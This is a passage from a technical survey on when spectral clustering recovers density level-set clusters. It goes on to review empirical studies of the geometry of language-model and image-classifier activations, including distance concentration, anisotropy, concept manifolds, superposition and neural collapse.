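2. Keep the items where $\hat p$ exceeds $\lambda - D\sigma^{1-\epsilon}$, for some constants $D > 0$ and $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½. This slack stops estimation errors from removing items just inside the level set, and it vanishes as σ shrinks.
3. Run spectral clustering on the remaining items with the same σ.

Hofmeyr proved that if the level set has $c$ components and the researcher asks for $c$ clusters, the clusters converge to the components with probability one as $n$ grows and σ shrinks at a suitable rate. Since a finite set of points can't fill a solid region, a cluster here means the region within distance $\sigma^{1-2\epsilon}$ of its items. The result holds for the unnormalised Laplacian and for the normalised one with or without self-edges.

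The researcher can also estimate $c$, the number of clusters, by counting the eigenvalues below the cutoff $K(\sigma^{-\sqrt\epsilon})$. In the limit, the first $c$ eigenvalues become negligible compared with this cutoff, while the next one becomes far larger than it. For a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$, the cutoff is $e^{-10}$, and the similarity across a gap of 1 is $e^{-100}$. In large samples, this count gives the correct number of clusters, which a ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues cannot do at a very small $\sigma$.

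The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The items are independent draws from a distribution that has a density in all $d$ dimensions, with $d \ge 2$. Items that lie exactly on a surface have no such density.
- The gradient of the density is bounded, which rules out jumps.
- The density isn't flat near $\lambda$. Lowering the level by a small amount $g$ may only add points within a distance $Cg$ of the level set, for some constant $C$.
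- The kernel is positive and decays quickly, as in the maximum-margin theorem.

Hofmeyr writes that finite mixtures of Gaussians meet the conditions on the density at every level, but the flatness condition fails if $\lambda$ is exactly the height of a peak, because lowering the level by $g$ then adds points about $\sqrt g$ away. This exception is minor because a mixture has few such levels.

### Why the two limits now agree

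The proof first bounds the error of the density estimate. Everywhere in the space, it is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\sigma)}{n\sigma^d}} + \sigma .$$

The first term comes from sampling and the second from the kernel's blurring. If both are smaller than the slack, every surviving item lies close to the level set, and every point of the level set has a surviving item within $\sigma^{1-\epsilon}$. A path through surviving items can therefore cross a component in steps of at most a constant times $\sigma^{1-\epsilon}$, which tends to zero. The components stay a fixed distance $\Delta$ apart, so the difference $\delta$ between the spacing and the connecting distance approaches $\Delta$. The maximum-margin theorem then applies once $\sigma$ is small compared with $\Delta/\sqrt{\ln n}$.

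For a sample from a single connected region, no σ could meet the conditions of both kinds of theorem. Once the sparse points are removed, σ only has to be much larger than the distances between neighboring points within a component and much smaller than the gaps between components. In a large sample, a wide range of σ meets both conditions.

### Keeping the kernel scale fixed

Pelletier and Pudlo (2011), in *Operator Norm Convergence of Spectral Clustering on Level Sets*, had proved a similar result for a kernel scale $h$ that stays fixed as the sample grows. Their similarity is zero for items more than $h$ apart. If $h$ is smaller than the narrowest gap between components, a random walk on the surviving items cannot cross from one component to another. Pelletier and Pudlo showed that the spectral coordinates of each component then gather around a single point, so k-means finds the components.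 Splitting the graph into its connected pieces would give the same clusters without computing eigenvectors.

The eigenvectors become useful when $h$ is slightly larger than the narrowest gap. A few edges then join two components, so connectivity alone no longer separates them, but Pelletier and Pudlo proved that the spectral coordinates still do, up to some larger scale $h_{\max}$. That scale depends only on the density, which the researcher doesn't know. Their theorem also assumes that the correct number of clusters is known in advance.

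Hofmeyr's theorem covers two cases that earlier work listed as open problems, a shrinking scale and the Gaussian kernel. As the scale σ shrinks, it eventually falls below the width of any gap between clusters, so the researcher doesn't need to know that width. But the theorem doesn't give the sample size at which this happens, so it helps little with a single finite sample.

### Dense bridges

Removing sparse points protects against scattered outliers but not against a dense bridge. Suppose the two rings with the three-point bridge also have a stray point 3 units outside the outer ring. At σ = 0.5, the stray point has degree 1.00, all of it from its self-edge. Ring points away from the bridge have degrees of about 1.7, and the bridge points have degrees of at least 1.79. A threshold of 1.5 removes the stray point and keeps the bridge. Any threshold high enough to remove the bridge also removes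 most of both rings.

By Hartigan's definition, the rings form one cluster because a path through a dense region joins them. The normalised cut can still separate them, because it also favours short boundaries, such as one across a thin but dense thread. A cluster found by ordinary spectral clustering at a moderate σ therefore may not be a component of a level set.

*Path-Based Spectral Clustering* (Little, Maggioni and Murphy, 2017) handles outliers by changing the distance between points. The new distance is the longest step on a path through the data from one point to the other, with the path chosen to make that step as short as possible. Single linkage uses the same distance. The method removes every point whose $m$-th nearest neighbour by this distance is too far away. This removes both isolated points and remote clumps of up to $m$ points, such as the pair of strays that caused the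 normalised Laplacian without self-edges to fail. The method then runs spectral clustering on the remaining points, using the new distance in the kernel.

Little and colleagues model clusters as thin tubes around low-dimensional sets, with noise spread evenly through the surrounding high-dimensional space. Under suitable conditions, the largest gap between eigenvalues gives the right number of clusters, and the labels are correct with high probability. The noise points can outnumber the clustered items because they are spread over such a large volume. If the sets have dimension $d$ and the space has dimension $D$, the number of noise points can grow roughly like the size of the smallest cluster raised to the power $D/(d+1)$. The method can fail when noise is concentrated. In one example, it fails on two balls joined by a bridge as dense as the balls, but succeeds when the bridge is sparser.

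### Choosing λ

Hofmeyr's theorem says what a cluster means once $\lambda$ is fixed, but it does not say which $\lambda$ to use. Consider a made-up density on a line with two pairs of peaks. Each broad peak is 10 units wide and holds 2% of the items per unit of length. Each tall peak is 1 unit wide and holds 26% per unit. The valley between the broad peaks has a height of 1, the valley between the tall peaks has a height of 8, and the stretch between the two pairs has a height of 0.5. (Smoothing the steps slightly would satisfy the condition on the gradient.)

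| λ (% of items per unit) | Clusters | Items removed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | everything together | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | the broad pair; the tall pair | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | each broad peak; the tall pair | 4% |
| 2 to 8 | the tall pair | 44% |
| 8 to 26 | each tall peak | 48% |

The density has four peaks, but no threshold $\lambda$ gives four clusters. Two separate ranges of $\lambda$ give two clusters each. The clusters are the two pairs of peaks in one range, and the halves of a single pair in the other, with almost half of the items left out. All of these clusterings correctly describe the same distribution, so Pelletier and Pudlo treat the threshold as a level of resolution.

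One way to avoid choosing a single $\lambda$ is to report the *cluster tree*, which records how the components split and disappear as $\lambda$ rises. *Cluster Trees on Manifolds* (2013) points out that the tree summarises the density across all levels. In the example, it would show all four peaks. Rinaldo and Wasserman (2010), in *Generalized Density Clustering*, recommend presenting results for several values of $\lambda$.

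They also mention the common practice of choosing $\lambda$ so that the level set holds a given share of the probability. In high dimensions, this share is much easier to interpret than a density. For a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the density at a typical item is about $e^{-384}$ times the density at the centre, so a threshold of 1% of the peak density would remove practically everything.

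The heights of the peaks also depend on the input text. If a researcher doubles the share of French sentences, the density of French activations rises relative to the rest. At a fixed $\lambda$, a French cluster may then appear even though the network has not changed.

### The metric and the layer

An invertible linear change of coordinates multiplies the density by the same constant everywhere, so the same clusters appear at a different $\lambda$. The maximum-margin partition may differ, however, because stretching one axis can change which gap is widest. In a finite sample, the scaling still affects how well a kernel based on Euclidean distance can estimate the density.

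Nonlinear changes can create or destroy clusters. For example, replacing every number in the mixture of two bell curves with the share of the distribution below it spreads the numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so no $\lambda$ splits them into two clusters. This step loses no information, because it can be undone exactly. Dividing each activation by its length is also nonlinear, as is most of what a network does between layers. Two layers could therefore carry the same information about an input while only one has separate clusters, so a claim about level-set clusters has to specify the layer, the preprocessing and $\lambda$.

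### The cost of dimension

The theorem needs a σ that is large enough for the density estimate and small enough to keep the components apart. Hofmeyr's 2018 preprint gives the range

$$n^{-1/(d+1)} < \sigma < (\ln n)^{-\nu} ,$$

where $\nu$ can be any number above ½ for the Gaussian kernel. (Estimating the number of components takes a larger $\nu$.) If $n$ is too small, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and no σ qualifies. With $\nu$ just above ½, the range opens for good at roughly these sample sizes:

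| Dimension $d$ | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 million |
| 20 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 768 | $e^{3090}$, or about 10¹³⁴² |

A few million activations are easy to collect, but 768 is a typical width for a small language model. The calculation ignores all constants, including the unit of length, so it shows how the requirement grows with dimension but doesn't give a threshold for real data.

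The published version has a narrower range, from $\ln(n)\, n^{-1/(d+2)}$ to $(\ln n)^{-\ln\ln n}$. Hofmeyr had good reason to raise the lower limit, because at the preprint's limit the error of the density estimate can exceed the slack when $\epsilon$ is below ½. The new upper limit is stricter than necessary to recover the components. Taken literally, the published range is empty until there are about $e^{555}$ items for $d = 10$ and about $e^{113{,}000}$ for $d = 768$.

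Hofmeyr also gives a simpler condition that does not depend on constants. It is met by any σ proportional to $n^{-\delta}$ with $\delta$ between 0 and $1/(d+2)$. Halving σ then requires more than $2^{d+2}$ times as many items. That factor is 4,096 for $d = 10$ and about 10²³² for $d = 768$, so σ is effectively fixed for activations of that width.

### Whether low intrinsic dimension helps

Activations might lie near a surface of much lower dimension $m$. The number of items within σ of a given item would then be proportional to $n\sigma^m$ instead of $n\sigma^d$, so degrees would be reliable with far fewer items. If $m$ could replace $d$ in the table, collecting enough items would be easy for $m = 5$ but still infeasible for $m = 20$.

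Hofmeyr's theorem doesn't permit this replacement. Its density estimate divides by $\sigma^d$, so on a surface of lower dimension the estimate grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. Any fixed $\lambda$ eventually keeps the entire surface, including any sparse stretch between two dense patches. Separating the patches would require measuring density relative to the surface.

Rinaldo and Wasserman get further by fixing the scale. They blur the distribution with a kernel of width $h$ and use the level sets of the blurred density, which exists even when the original distribution has no density. Their simplest example is a distribution concentrated on a few separate points. It has no ordinary density, but its clusters are obvious in any number of dimensions, and the level set of the blurred density has one blob around each point. For fixed $h$, the error in estimating the blurred density from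 $n$ samples shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ in any dimension.

How sharp the clusters are also matters. If empty space surrounds them, the expected share of items that the method wrongly keeps or removes falls at the rate $1/n$. If the density declines gradually through $\lambda$, the guaranteed rate in full dimension is typically only $(\ln n/n)^{1/(d+2)}$. Rinaldo and Wasserman point out that exact boundaries are often unimportant. If missing part of a true cluster is the only mistake that counts, a fixed $h$ again gives a rate that doesn't depend on dimension. They suspect that this is why clustering so often works in high dimensions.

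Rinaldo and Wasserman warn, however, that the constants in these rates may depend heavily on $d$. Also, $h$ must be small enough that blurring doesn't merge the clusters, and how small again depends on the unknown distance between them. For wide activations, then, a researcher can reasonably hope to estimate at most the set of connected dense regions at a stated level of blur. Two groups closer together than that blur may count as one, and collecting more text will not separate them.

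## Whether activations form separated dense regions

Theorems about spectral clustering are useful for activations only if activations resemble the data they describe. Activations that belong together have to be close to each other, empty or sparse space has to separate the groups, and the sample has to represent its source. Researchers have measured most of these properties in neural networks, usually for other reasons, and the results differ between models and between layers of the same model.

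### Nearly equal distances

In high-dimensional space, most pairs of random points are about equally far apart, because the squared distance between them is a sum with one term per coordinate, and a sum of many independent terms varies little relative to its size. If every coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, two points in $p$ dimensions are typically $\sqrt{2p}$ apart, give or take about 1. For $p = 4{,}096$, a common width for a language model, the distance is typically 90.5, give or take about 1.

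Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, tested whether distances between activations concentrate in five language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They recorded the last-layer activation at the end of 50,000 short snippets from each of three text collections. Distances concentrated in all five models, though less tightly than for random points. In Pythia, for example, no two activations for snippets from a collection of books were closer than 15, and only two distances were below 20.

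Concentration also produces *hubs*, items that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Nielsen and colleagues counted an item as a hub if at least 100 others had it among their ten nearest neighbours. The hubs among the snippets had neighbours with quite different meanings. In a nearest-neighbour graph, such an item joins unrelated groups, much as the three bridge points joined the two rings. Hubs also appeared among the vectors the models use to represent output tokens. Most of these hubs were junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces. They appeared even in Llama, Mistral and OLMo, where the distances between these vectors did not concentrate.

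To predict the next token, a language model takes the inner product, not the Euclidean distance, between the current activation and each token's output vector, and turns the results into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a dissimilarity based on these probabilities does not concentrate unless the model assigns all tokens about the same probability. This dissimilarity does produce hubs, but they are common tokens such as "the", which are often good guesses. On one collection, Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% when it didn't. So Euclidean distance, which the researcher chooses, can be a poor measure of similarity even when the network's own comparisons work well.

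### What a kernel still detects

Nearly equal distances do not make spectral clustering useless, but they change what it responds to. Couillet and Benaych-Georges (2015), in *Kernel Spectral Clustering of Large Dimensional Data*, studied data with several groups, where the items in each group follow a multivariate bell curve with its own mean and covariance. They let the number of items $n$ and the number of dimensions $p$ grow at the same rate, and considered similarities of the form

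$$A_{ij} = f\!\left(\tfrac1p\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2\right).$$

The Gaussian similarity is the case $f(t) = \exp(-pt/\sigma^2)$. If the group means stay a bounded distance apart, all the scaled squared distances converge to a single number $\tau$, which is twice the average variance per coordinate. All similarities between different items therefore converge to $f(\tau)$, and information about the groups remains only in the small deviations from it. For a deviation $\varepsilon$,

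$$f(\tau+\varepsilon) \approx f(\tau) + f'(\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 f''(\tau)\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

Couillet and Benaych-Georges proved that the kernel influences the result only through $f(\tau)$, $f'(\tau)$ and $f''(\tau)$. Differences between group means have no effect on the result if $f'(\tau) = 0$, and differences in the shape of the covariances have none if $f''(\tau) = 0$. The similarity doesn't have to decrease with distance, because two items from the same group may be further apart than two from different groups.

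In this setting, the kernel scale σ therefore has to be comparable to $\sqrt p$. Suppose distances range from 85 to 95, as they would for a few thousand random points in 4,096 dimensions. At σ = 90, the closest pair is about 25% more similar than the farthest pair. At σ = 9, it is billions of times more similar, so a few pairs that happen to be close dominate the graph.

Within the workable range, σ sets the weight of differences in covariance shape relative to differences in means. For the Gaussian kernel, $f''(\tau)/f'(\tau) = -p/\sigma^2$, so doubling σ divides this relative weight by four. If all groups have the same covariance, the choice of σ makes no difference in the limit, and a linear $f$ would work just as well.

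A calculation from their formulas shows that the second eigenvector can recover groups that are barely detectable from individual distances. Take 4,096 items in 4,096 dimensions, half from each of two groups with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 4 apart. Two items from the same group are typically 90.51 apart and two from different groups 90.60 apart, but individual distances vary by about 1, so a single distance is almost useless for telling whether two items share a group. The second eigenvector still has a squared correlation of 0.75 with the true grouping, and splitting the items by the signs of its entries puts about 96% of them in the right group. If the means were less than 2 apart, the eigenvector would contain no information about the groups.

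These groups fit neither earlier description of a cluster. The maximum-margin partition would isolate a single item, probably one with an unusually long vector. The groups also do not form separate dense regions, because most items lie about 64 from their group's mean and the two means are only 4 apart. The two balls of radius 64 that contain these items therefore overlap almost completely. The eigenvector still separates the groups because it combines a tiny amount of evidence from every pair of items.

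Couillet and Benaych-Georges compared their predictions with a Gaussian-kernel clustering of 192 images of handwritten zeros, ones and twos. The images are not normally distributed, but the average and spread of the eigenvector entries for each digit looked close to the theory. They also warn against relying on eigenvalue counts, because with a specially chosen polynomial kernel, one of the four leading eigenvectors for a three-group sample was unrelated to the groups, although its eigenvalue was clearly separated from the rest. The theory also assumes that no direction has much more variance than the others, and that assumption fails badly for many language models.

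### Large coordinates and a shared direction

A few coordinates of an activation can be far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the models with huge values, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers, whereas in the others it took hundreds of directions to account for that much.

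In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the same kind of imbalance in sentence representations from 19 models. GPT-2 had 41% of its variance in one of its 768 coordinates. That coordinate also accounts for 41% of the average squared distance between two sentences, because each coordinate contributes in proportion to its variance. If all coordinates had equal variance, it would account for 0.13%.

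On a uniform rectangle, the limiting cut runs across the middle of the long side. A cloud of activations with most of its variance in one direction resembles a very long rectangle, so spectral clustering of GPT-2 activations with $k=2$ may just divide large values of one coordinate from small ones, even if there is no gap between them.

Activations may also share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the average activation of each token type with the average over all types. In GPT-2, the length of the overall average grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The average for a typical token type lies 0.8 times that length from the overall average in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. If these deviations point in unrelated directions, the averages for two token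 types have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) of about $1/(1+0.8^2) = 0.61$ in the earlier layers and $1/(1+0.3^2) = 0.92$ in the last. After *centring*, which subtracts the overall average from every vector, the cosine would be about 0.

The most extreme case comes from Mamba, a model that reads text by updating a running state instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that the final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's token outputs instead gave more varied vectors, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.453. The choice of which vector to record can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

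Centring can change which item is nearest. Suppose the average activation is (100, 0, 0), and consider three items:

$$a = (100, 1, 0), \quad b = (100, 4, 0), \quad c = (100, 0, 1).$$

Items $a$ and $b$ express the same property with different strengths, and $c$ expresses another property.

| Measure | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $c$ | Nearest to $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, with or without centring | 3 | 1.41 | $c$ |
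| Cosine similarity | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | $c$ |
| Cosine similarity after centring | 1 | 0 | $b$ |

Centring never changes Euclidean distances, because it shifts all the points equally. When activations share a large component, cosine similarity ranks neighbours much as Euclidean distance does, so a researcher who switches to cosine without centring may gain nothing. Parupudi found that Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine similarity at ranking sentence pairs, by at most 0.006 on average in rank correlation with human labels.

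Removing the dominant directions helps more. On the nine models with the most uneven variance, Parupudi raised cosine similarity's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 by removing the ten directions of greatest variance. Removing ten random directions instead hardly reduced the advantage that other similarity measures had over cosine. On the ten models with more even variance, removing the top directions slightly lowered the score, because those directions contained useful information. An older remedy, from *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

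Each of these steps changes which gap is widest. Standardising GPT-2 activations stops any one coordinate from dominating the clustering, but it also amplifies coordinates that barely vary and may be mostly noise. A researcher should at least report the share of variance in the largest coordinate and whether the clusters remain after standardising.

### Representations without gaps

The activations for some closely studied concepts form curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and its activations for different counts lie along a curved, low-dimensional surface, or *manifold*. Learned features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, each covering a range of counts. Spectral clustering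 would cut the curve, like the uniform interval, near the middle of whatever range of line lengths the researcher had sampled.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that activations for concepts from several domains form curved shapes, or manifolds, and shows that moving an activation smoothly from one concept's average to another's changes the model's output along the way. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) gives a theory of such manifolds, in which cosine similarities between activations encode distances along the manifold. If the theory is right, small distances reliably identify related values of a concept, even though no gaps separate groups of values.

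Activations for the days of the week are the best-known example of a closed curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found rings for weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along the rings matched distances between the model's output distributions.

A ring is harder for spectral clustering than an interval, where the second eigenvalue has only one eigenfunction. On a uniform ring with position given by an angle $\theta$, the limiting problem $-u'' = \lambda u$ has two solutions for the second eigenvalue, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Any mixture of the two is also a solution, and up to scale each mixture has the form

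$$\cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

for some angle $\varphi$. It changes sign at two opposite points, and since $\varphi$ can be any angle, every diameter is an equally good cut. A larger sample doesn't settle the choice, because only the two-dimensional space of solutions converges. Using a third eigenvector doesn't help, because k-means then has to divide a circle into arcs and can start anywhere.

A very small difference in edge weights can determine where a graph is cut. Suppose seven vertices represent the days of the week, with an edge of weight 1 between each day and the next, including Sunday and Monday. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, then 0.75 twice, 2.45 twice and 3.80 twice. Splitting the week into three consecutive days and the other four gives the same ratio cut, 1.17, wherever the three days begin. But if the edge between Sunday and Monday is 1% weaker than the others, the second eigenvector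 is unique. It changes sign between Sunday and Monday and is exactly zero at Thursday, on the opposite side of the ring. A researcher might describe the result as early and late parts of the week, although it depends entirely on the 1% difference in one edge.

Whether the model uses the ring as a continuum is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this by moving an activation around the weekday ring at layer 2 and measuring how quickly the activations in layers 3 to 31 changed in response. If every point on the ring stood for a meaningful value, the later activations should change at a fairly steady rate. The results favoured seven discrete states. In that case, clustering with $k=7$ would recover the days, but with $k=2$ the cut remains arbitrary because seven evenly spaced states have the same symmetry as the graph above. The gaps may partly come from the words themselves, since no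 text mentions a day halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Many of these shapes come from averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) takes the mean activation for each value of an ordered concept and studies how these means are arranged. It cautions that the activations of individual tokens may not lie near the curve through the means. The activations for a single value could form several separate groups, or spread so widely that they overlap with those for neighbouring values. A ring of averages therefore does not show whether there are gaps between individual activations.

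Token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before any processing, are less regular than a smooth manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ of each token. On a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, this count grows like $r^m$, so plotting its logarithm against $\ln r$ gives a straight line with slope $m$. A significant change of slope rules out a gently curved surface near that token.

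| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, and passing it proves nothing. Sharp bends in a surface could also cause failures. The varying dimension is probably the bigger problem for clustering, because an item's degree then depends on the local dimension as well as on how crowded its neighbourhood is, so a single threshold on degree means different things in different places. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work that found completely isolated tokens in most of the models, and a maximum-margin partition would split those tokens off first.

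*From Directions to Regions* (2026) modelled the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with ten directions of variation. The regions in Gemma mostly grouped activations by token type, while those in Llama were broader and grouped them more by meaning. These regions show that nearby activations often have something in common, but they are not evidence of sparse space between groups, because a mixture model assigns regions to any data. It would cover even a continuous curve with a row of overlapping regions.

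### Sums of many features

Superposition raises a different problem, because an activation may belong to many groups at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and proves that under certain conditions only one such dictionary is efficient. Its example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which involves tennis, two named players, England and a decisive victory. A partition has to put this headline in one cluster, even though the headline has as much in common with other texts about England as with those about tennis.

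Their theory predicts that small sparse autoencoders find the most common of these directions and that larger ones find them too. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found by autoencoders with about 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. These matches support the idea that activations are sums of recurring parts, although many features had no match.

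Shared features are also hard to see in distances because each activation is a sum of many features. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. Suppose two activations each have 300 active features of strength 1, and all feature directions are orthogonal. If the activations share no features, the distance between them is √600, or about 24.5. If they share ten, it is √580, or about 24.1. So ten shared features, enough to describe a topic in some detail, reduce the distance by less than 2%.

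The eigenvectors may also mix features together. If three independent features have equal strength and each is present in half of the items, the items sit at the eight corners of a cube, and splitting the cube by any one feature gives the same normalised cut. As on the ring, the second eigenvalue is repeated. Here it appears three times, and its eigenvectors include every mixture of the three splits. With $k=8$ the clusters are the corners, but each corner is a combination of features, and $m$ features have $2^m$ combinations. If one feature is much stronger than the others, spectral clustering with $k=2$ splits the items by that feature alone. Clustering the learned features instead of the activations avoids some of these difficulties.

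### Repeated text and dependent tokens

Tokens from one text are not independent, because they share its topic, author and format. Suppose a researcher records 100 tokens from each of 1,000 texts, and some property of the activations has a correlation of 0.1 between tokens of the same text. By the standard formula for samples that come in groups, the 100,000 tokens estimate the average of that property only as precisely as

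$$\frac{100{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 9{,}200$$

independent tokens would. For a correlation of 0.5 the number falls to about 2,000. Agreement between two halves of the data is also misleading if tokens from the same text appear in both halves, so the researcher should divide the data by text.

Repeated passages are a bigger problem because their activations are much closer together than the rest, which are nearly equal distances apart. Suppose 10,000 activations are all about 90 apart, except for 50 that come from copies of the same licence notice and are almost identical. At σ = 30, two unrelated activations have a similarity of $e^{-9}$, or 0.0001. An ordinary activation has a total similarity of 1.2 to all the others, while each copy has a total similarity of 49 to the other copies. Without self-edges, separating the 50 copies gives a normalised cut of 0.03, whereas dividing the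 whole set into random halves gives 1. Spectral clustering therefore separates the copies first. Their cluster is dense, has a wide gap around it and is stable from sample to sample if the notice is common. It satisfies every assumption of the theorems, but it reflects the text collection and provides little information about the model.

### Neural collapse

The clearest case of separated clusters comes from image classifiers. When training continues long after the network has learned to classify its training images, the last-layer activations of each class converge towards a single point. The class means end up equally long and equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues described this as *neural collapse* in 2020.

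Collapsed activations meet the conditions of all the theorems when $k$ equals the number of classes. The connecting distance $r$ within each class is close to zero while the spacing Δ between classes is not, so spectral clustering recovers the classes over a very wide range of σ. Researchers learn nothing new from these clusters, because they match the labels the network was trained to produce. For smaller $k$, the choice of which classes to merge is arbitrary because all the classes are equally far apart.

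The evidence for language models is weaker. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured signs of neural collapse in hundreds of language models, treating the next token as the class. The signs were stronger in larger models and those trained for longer, and they correlated with how well the models predicted new text. However, models can follow this trend and still be very far from collapse.

In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped activations from the next-to-last layer of 14 language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by the token that came next. He then sorted these tokens into ten categories with k-means. In all but one unusual model, differences between categories accounted for 4–12% of the variance in the activations, and differences between tokens within a category for 4–13%. The remaining 79–91% was variation between contexts with the same next token. These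 shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context and is not a sign of unfinished training. If the right choice between tokens of the same category depends on the context, their activations have to differ, and he proved for the binary case that this requires a minimum amount of spread. He also found an error in a common measurement. Studies of collapse often report that the centred class means have an average cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes, as the theory of collapse predicts. But centred vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ always sum to zero, so

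$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|v_k\|^2 + \sum_{j\ne k} v_j^\top v_k .$$

If all the vectors have the same length, their average cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ in any arrangement, so this value is not evidence of collapse.

Clusters can exist even when the difference between them accounts for little of the variance. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the difference between the two groups accounted for only 0.1% of the variance, but spectral clustering put 96% of the items in the right group. The method succeeded because the remaining variance was spread evenly over thousands of directions, which is not the case for activations in models like GPT-2.

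Abrahao's comparison with artificial data is more troubling. He ran k-means on both the real activations and Gaussian point clouds with the same covariance but no groups. The categories in the real activations were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as those in the artificial clouds. This is a strict comparison, because the covariance already includes any differences between real categories. But it shows that most of the apparent separation in such an analysis could come from k-means dividing an elongated cloud.

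### Density peaks and intrinsic dimension

Studies that look for peaks in the density come closest to testing Hartigan's definition of a cluster. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applies this approach to ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. At layer 142 the activations form two large peaks, one for animals and one for artefacts. Over the next ten or so layers these split into smaller peaks and finally into peaks for individual classes, largely following the hierarchy of categories in the image collection. Because of this hierarchy, the classes are not all equally far apart in these layers, so a small number of clusters there can also be meaningful.

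Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, did the same for language models answering multiple-choice questions. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt for 9,181 questions on 57 subjects. Their method estimates the density at each activation from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour, and merges two density peaks if the dip between them could be a chance fluctuation. It therefore doesn't need the number of clusters in advance or force a continuous cloud into pieces.

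In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, the peaks matched the subjects closely when each prompt began with five solved examples. At layer 4, in 75 of the 77 peaks, more than 80% of the questions were on one subject. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match between two groupings and 1 for a perfect one, reached 0.82. For Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, it reached 0.72 and 0.63. Related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, also had neighbouring peaks.

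Without the solved examples, the index stayed below 0.27, and only about 20% of the items in Llama 3 8B were dense enough for the method to assign them reliably, compared with 60% with the examples. The examples may help the model recognise the subject, as Doimo and colleagues suggest. But the researchers drew them from a set with only five per subject, so all the prompts on a subject presumably contained the same five examples in different orders. Any two of these prompts would therefore share most of their text, and the peaks may partly be groups of near-duplicates. Using five examples per prompt, with none shared between prompts, would separate the two explanations.

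When Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task, four or five large peaks appeared in the second half of each network, most of them corresponding to one of the answer letters A to D. In Llama 3 8B, these peaks held more than 70% of the items, and over 90% of the items in a typical peak had the same letter. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B formed similar peaks when the prompts contained examples, and Llama 2 70B did so to a lesser extent, but Llama 3 8B with five examples had 70% of its items in a single mixed peak. A model can answer correctly without separate peaks, because its activations only need to be on the right side of a decision boundary and may lie very close to it.

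The same study estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of each layer, the number of dimensions that the activations fill locally. The estimate uses the ratio of the distances from an item to its 32nd and 16th nearest neighbours. By the same power law that Robinson and colleagues used, doubling the number of neighbours in $m$ dimensions multiplies the distance by about $2^{1/m}$. A ratio of 1.32 indicates 2.5 dimensions, and a ratio of 1.05 indicates 14. At higher dimensions, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the ratio. Lowering the ratio from 1.043 to 1.033 raises the estimate from about 16 to 21.

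| Llama 3 8B | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| After the first attention block | 2.5 |
| Around layer 16, no examples | 14 |
| Around layer 16, five examples | 16.5 |
| Around layer 16, fine-tuned | 21 |

The dimension falls sharply over the three layers after layer 16. These dimensions are far below the 4,096 coordinates of an activation, which helps explain why Nielsen and colleagues found less concentration than in random data. Distances between random points vary by about 18% in 15 dimensions, but by only 1% in 4,096.

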